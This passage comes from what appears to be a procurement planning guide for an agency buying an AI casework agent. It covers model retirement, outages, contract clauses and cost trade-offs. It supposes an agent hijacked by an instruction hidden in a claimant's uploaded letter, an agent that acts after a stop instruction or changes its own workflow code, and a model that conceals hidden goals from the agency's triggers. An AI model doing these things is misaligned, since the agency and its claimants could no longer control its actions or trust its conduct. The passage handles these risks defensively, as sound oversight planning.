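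If the supplier is a start-up, it could fail in the market correction that the Slow Burn scenario places in 2028, halfway through the contract. The agency would then need its data and workflow code in a usable form, and caseworkers who still know how to do the job.

Attackers in Slow Burn also hijack agents. The agency meets the main condition for hijacking from the first day, because its agent reads documents that outsiders send in. A claimant could hide an instruction to the agent in an uploaded letter.

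### Four hazards and their owners

The programme office, IT staff and procurement officer turn these answers into a table. The owner in the last column is the person who must act when the trigger occurs.

| Hazard | Control | Requirement on the supplier | Evidence | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed misbehaviour | The agent can't edit live code, logs or its own permissions, and the database limits changes per hour | Send the agency a record of every action, by a route that the agent can't alter | Staff try to break each limit from the agent's account and add invented claimants to the queue | The agent tries to exceed a permission or acts after a stop instruction | Head of IT security |
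| Harmful model update | The old version stays in use until the new one passes the agency's tests | Give 30 days' notice of any change and run both versions side by side | Results from both versions on 1,000 old cases | More than 2% of outcomes change, or the agent acts alone where it used to ask a caseworker | Programme manager |
| Sudden loss of supply | The agency tests a second model, from another developer, every quarter | Name every model the product depends on, and deliver data and workflow code monthly | IT staff load the delivery on the agency's own machines | The service is down for four hours, or a developer announces that it will retire the model | Head of IT operations |
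| Staff unable to resume the work | Caseworkers process urgent cases by hand for one day each quarter | Keep unfinished cases readable without the agent | The number of cases completed in the drill | Staff complete fewer than 200 urgent cases in the day | Head of casework |

The procurement officer doesn't own any of the triggers, but is the person who can withhold payment or give notice under the contract. Each owner should therefore tell the officer about a trigger within a day of it occurring.

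A more obvious control for concealed misbehaviour would be to have a caseworker check every draft. At five minutes each, 1,000 drafts take 83 hours, or a full day's work for about eleven people. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. Rojas would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor the network continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still wanted people in the loop.

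The agency has enough staff time to check the riskiest drafts, which are the ones that change a payment. If 150 of the 1,000 do, checking them takes 12.5 hours, less than two people's time. Caseworkers can also check a random sample of the rest. A tired caseworker may still approve drafts without reading them, so the agency should include a few deliberately wrong ones and count how many the caseworkers catch.

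### Changes to the model and the software around it

The agency will almost certainly have to accept a different model before the contract ends. Anthropic's schedule for retiring models, *Model deprecations*, guarantees Claude Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027, about ten months into the contract. Most of the models Anthropic has retired in 2026 lasted 12 to 16 months from the date in their names. If that continues, an agent built on Claude will need at least two new models by the end of 2029.

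Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for general models and three for specialised versions, but may give only two weeks for a preview model. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The agency should therefore prohibit the supplier from running the agent on a preview model. It should also require the supplier to pass on notices, because a developer emails its own customers and may not know the agency exists.

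An agent can get worse even when the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three separate product changes and says the model weights were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The invented agency would handle 30,000 cases in six weeks. A clause that covers only new model versions would have missed all three changes, so the agency's clause also has to cover changes to instructions, tools and settings.

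Buyers can't rely on the paperwork to reveal such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system in a supplier's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with one Claude model and failed a security test the next day, which suggests an unannounced change. The trial was small and manual, however, and a single failure could also be chance.

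The agency can measure changes itself with a simple statistic from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely:

drift = test cases with a different type of outcome ÷ all test cases

Here the type of outcome is what the agent does with a case, such as drafting a decision, declining to answer or passing the case to a caseworker. The agency runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases. If the type of outcome changes in 24 cases, the drift is 2.4%, above the 2% trigger. The changes may be improvements, so staff read those 24 cases before deciding. Drift doesn't include cases where the new version still drafts an award but gets the amount wrong, so staff need to check amounts separately.

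An agent can also treat the same case differently on two runs. Before setting the trigger, the agency should run the old version twice and compare the results. If the drift between those runs is 1.5%, a trigger of 2% will sometimes go off by chance. The second trigger in that row matters more for safety, because it stops the update if the new version acts without asking in even one case.

### Losing the agent overnight

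A notice period would not have helped customers of Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the government's order that Friday afternoon and took the models offline the same day. GSA had removed Anthropic from its catalogue on 27 February because of President Trump's order to stop using the company's products, and it reversed the decision only after a court order on 26 March. An interruption as long as that removal would leave the invented agency with about 19,000 unprocessed cases.

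FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that agencies were unevenly prepared. The Treasury said that roughly 100 engineers had moved easily from Claude to other coding tools. The State Department had built its chatbot on several models, and a source there felt the order had shown that this was the right choice. NASA had two chatbots with no clear alternative. The health department switched off Claude before asking its divisions to find out what depended on it.

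These accounts come mostly from the agencies themselves and concern tools for drafting and coding. An agent with access to case records would be harder to replace, so the agency wants the list of models before it signs, and it tests a substitute every quarter.

Until the substitute is running, caseworkers have to handle the cases that can't wait. Suppose 200 of the day's 1,000 cases are urgent and a caseworker can finish eight a day by hand. The agency then needs 25 caseworkers who remember how to work without the agent. At $400 per person per day, four one-day drills a year cost $40,000. Even in Augmented Growth, many workers struggle when AI fails, so the agency can't assume experienced staff will keep their skills without practice.

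### Three clauses in plain words

The procurement officer drafts three clauses for the lawyers to review:

1. **Changes.** The supplier shall give the agency 30 days' notice before it changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or settings. It shall keep the existing version running until the agency accepts the new one in writing. If an outside developer allows less time, the supplier shall pass on the developer's notice within one working day. The agency owes no fee for a version it has not accepted.
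2. **Workflow code.** The supplier shall set up the agent so that it can propose a change to its workflow code but can't put the change into use. Only an employee whom the agency has named may do that. The supplier shall demonstrate this before acceptance and again for every new version. If the agent puts a change into use itself, the agency may switch it off and owes no fee until the supplier has found and fixed the cause.
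3. **Leaving.** If the agent acts after a stop instruction, fails the agency's tests twice or is unavailable for ten working days in a row, the agency may end the contract with 30 days' notice and without a penalty. Every month, the supplier shall deliver the agency's data, workflow code and unfinished cases in a format that the agency can use without the agent.

The supplier fully controls its compliance with the second clause but has less control over the first, because it can't keep a model running after the developer withdraws it. The one-day rule at least gives the agency most of whatever notice the developer gives. The federal clause requires notice of some harmful changes only within seven days after the contractor identifies them, so an agency buying under it would have to add its own requirement for advance notice.

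According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the same federal clause requires a contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the buyer configures the model. This duty covers only the clause's own requirements, so the agency still needs its own rule on workflow code.

In the third clause, the monthly delivery is as important as the right to leave. A bankrupt supplier won't help the agency move to another product, so the agency needs to have a recent copy already.

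### What flexibility is worth

The supplier also offers yearly renewal at a premium of 8%. The agency alone could decide each January whether to continue, at a price fixed now. Over three years, this would cost:

3 × $4 million × 0.08 = $0.96 million

Suppose the agency loses confidence in the agent but is tied to it for another year. It pays the $4 million fee, and errors cost a further $1 million because staff keep using a product that the agency has already paid for. Renewal pays if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss it avoids, is greater than the premium:

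chance × $5 million > $0.96 million, so the chance must exceed about 19%

The table shows how this break-even chance varies with the premium and the loss.

| Loss avoided | 4% premium ($0.48 million) | 8% premium ($0.96 million) | 12% premium ($1.44 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 24% | 48% | 72% |
| $5 million | 10% | 19% | 29% |
| $10 million | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| $40 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |

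None of the scenarios gives the agency this probability, but the people making the decision may not need to agree on it. If the security officer thinks it is 60% and the finance director thinks it is 25%, both should support paying 8% to avoid a $5 million loss. If the finance director thinks it is 10%, they disagree about whether to pay, but they know which number to discuss.

The simple calculation, which gives a break-even chance of 19%, leaves out timing. The agency can leave only in January 2028 or January 2029, so a problem that appears in 2029 doesn't count toward the 19%. The chance of a problem therefore has to be about 10% in each of the first two years. An agency that leaves early also stops paying the premium, which lowers the break-even chance to between 17% and 18%. If leaving avoids only 60% of the loss, because the agent has already made most of its errors, the simple calculation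 gives 32% instead of 19%.

A US federal agency can usually end a contract for convenience and pay the supplier a settlement. Because it can already leave early, though at considerable expense, it should pay less for the option to renew yearly than a company without that right.

### Three contracts in five futures

The officer compares three offers. A fixed term costs $4 million a year, and yearly renewal costs $4.32 million. A fixed term with the exit rights in the third clause costs $4.12 million a year, 3% more than the plain fixed term. Under all three, the agency pays nothing when the supplier can't deliver the service, but it still pays if it switches the agent off because it no longer trusts it.

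For each British scenario, the officer invents one plausible event. The table shows the total, in millions of dollars, of the premiums paid up to that event and the fees for an agent that the agency can't use.

| Scenario | Invented event | Fixed term | Yearly renewal | Fixed term with exit rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The supplier goes bankrupt on 1 July 2028 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Open Frontier | Attackers hijack the agent, and the agency switches it off for good on 1 April 2028 | 7.00 | 3.64 | 0.49 |
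| Augmented Growth | The agent works throughout | 0 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Transformation Economy | The developer's government cuts off access on 1 July 2029 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Take-Off | The agent acts after a stop instruction, and the agency switches it off for good on 1 July 2029 | 2.00 | 2.96 | 0.64 |

Exit rights are at most $0.36 million worse than the best offer, while yearly renewal can be up to $3.15 million worse and the fixed term up to $6.51 million worse. In Take-Off, yearly renewal costs the most because the last chance to leave is in January 2029, before the trouble starts. Even if the supplier charged 8% for exit rights, they would be at least as good as yearly renewal in every row.

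That result depends on the events the officer chose. Yearly renewal also lets the agency leave for reasons the officer didn't list, such as a lower price elsewhere. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have strong price competition. If an equally good agent cost $2 million in 2029, an agency with yearly renewal could save $2.32 million that year, less the cost of switching. In Augmented Growth, shortages of computing power could push prices up instead, so the agency should make sure the supplier can't raise the price at renewal.

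The Take-Off row is also optimistic, since it assumes the agent reveals its aims. If the agent conceals them, no trigger occurs and the costs are the same as in Augmented Growth. The fixed term would then look like the best offer, although the agency would be in the most danger.

Neither yearly renewal nor exit rights are strictly no-regret measures, since the agency pays for both in Augmented Growth and gets nothing back. At $0.36 million, the exit rights are inexpensive insurance. The terms that come closest to no-regret don't depend on a particular future:

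- **The right to test and refuse a new version.** Developers retire models in every scenario, so the agency will need this even if nothing goes wrong.
- **The limits on workflow code and access.** They protect against a bug or a hijacked agent as well as hidden goals, and cost mainly the time to approve changes.
- **The monthly delivery of data and code.** At perhaps $50,000 a year, it is useful whenever the agency changes supplier, including at the end of an uneventful contract.
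- **The manual drills.** They pay off in any long outage. They are most valuable in the Transformation Economy, where experienced staff leave and few juniors replace them.

### What the agency can't buy

The contract can't make the model's goals safe. The agency can limit the damage a deceptive model could do in its own office, but the developer has to check the model for hidden goals before selling it, and lawmakers would have to require that check if developers neglect it. The agency also can't stop attackers from using stolen or freely available models. Developers would have to secure their models against theft, and governments would have to defend shared infrastructure and agree on limits with one another.

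A contract also can't prevent a government from cutting off the supply. AP reports that after the June order, Anthropic argued that any power to block unsafe AI should belong to "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Only a legislature can create such a process, which could include a transition period for essential public services. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the argument, but an agency with 19,000 waiting claimants would share it.

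A single agency can't tell how many others depend on the same model. FedScoop looked at the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic's tools, a count it considered almost certainly too low. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, used Claude through another company's product on Amazon's cloud. A central buyer such as GSA, or the White House budget office, would have to collect this information and decide how much shared dependence is acceptable.

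Some terms would cost the agency more than the losses they prevent. A second agent running permanently in parallel might cost $2 million a year, or $6 million over the contract. If an outage would cost $3 million, the second agent wouldn't pay for itself even if the outage were certain. Keeping a tested substitute ready for $200,000 a year, or $600,000 over the contract, is worth it if the chance of the outage exceeds 20%. The head of IT operations should make that choice with the finance director. A warranty that the model has no hidden goals is also poor value. The supplier can't verify that claim, so an honest supplier will refuse to sign or charge heavily for the risk.

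The most expensive term would be full testing after every change. At $1 a trial, the 300,000 trials without a failure needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would cost $300,000 for each version. If the agent changes its workflow code 50 times a year, testing every change would cost $15 million a year, nearly four times the price of the agent. Grouping the changes into four releases a year would cut this to $1.2 million. The programme office should ask the supplier to quote for an agent that can't change its own code. If the changes save less than $1.2 million a year, the agency is better off without them.
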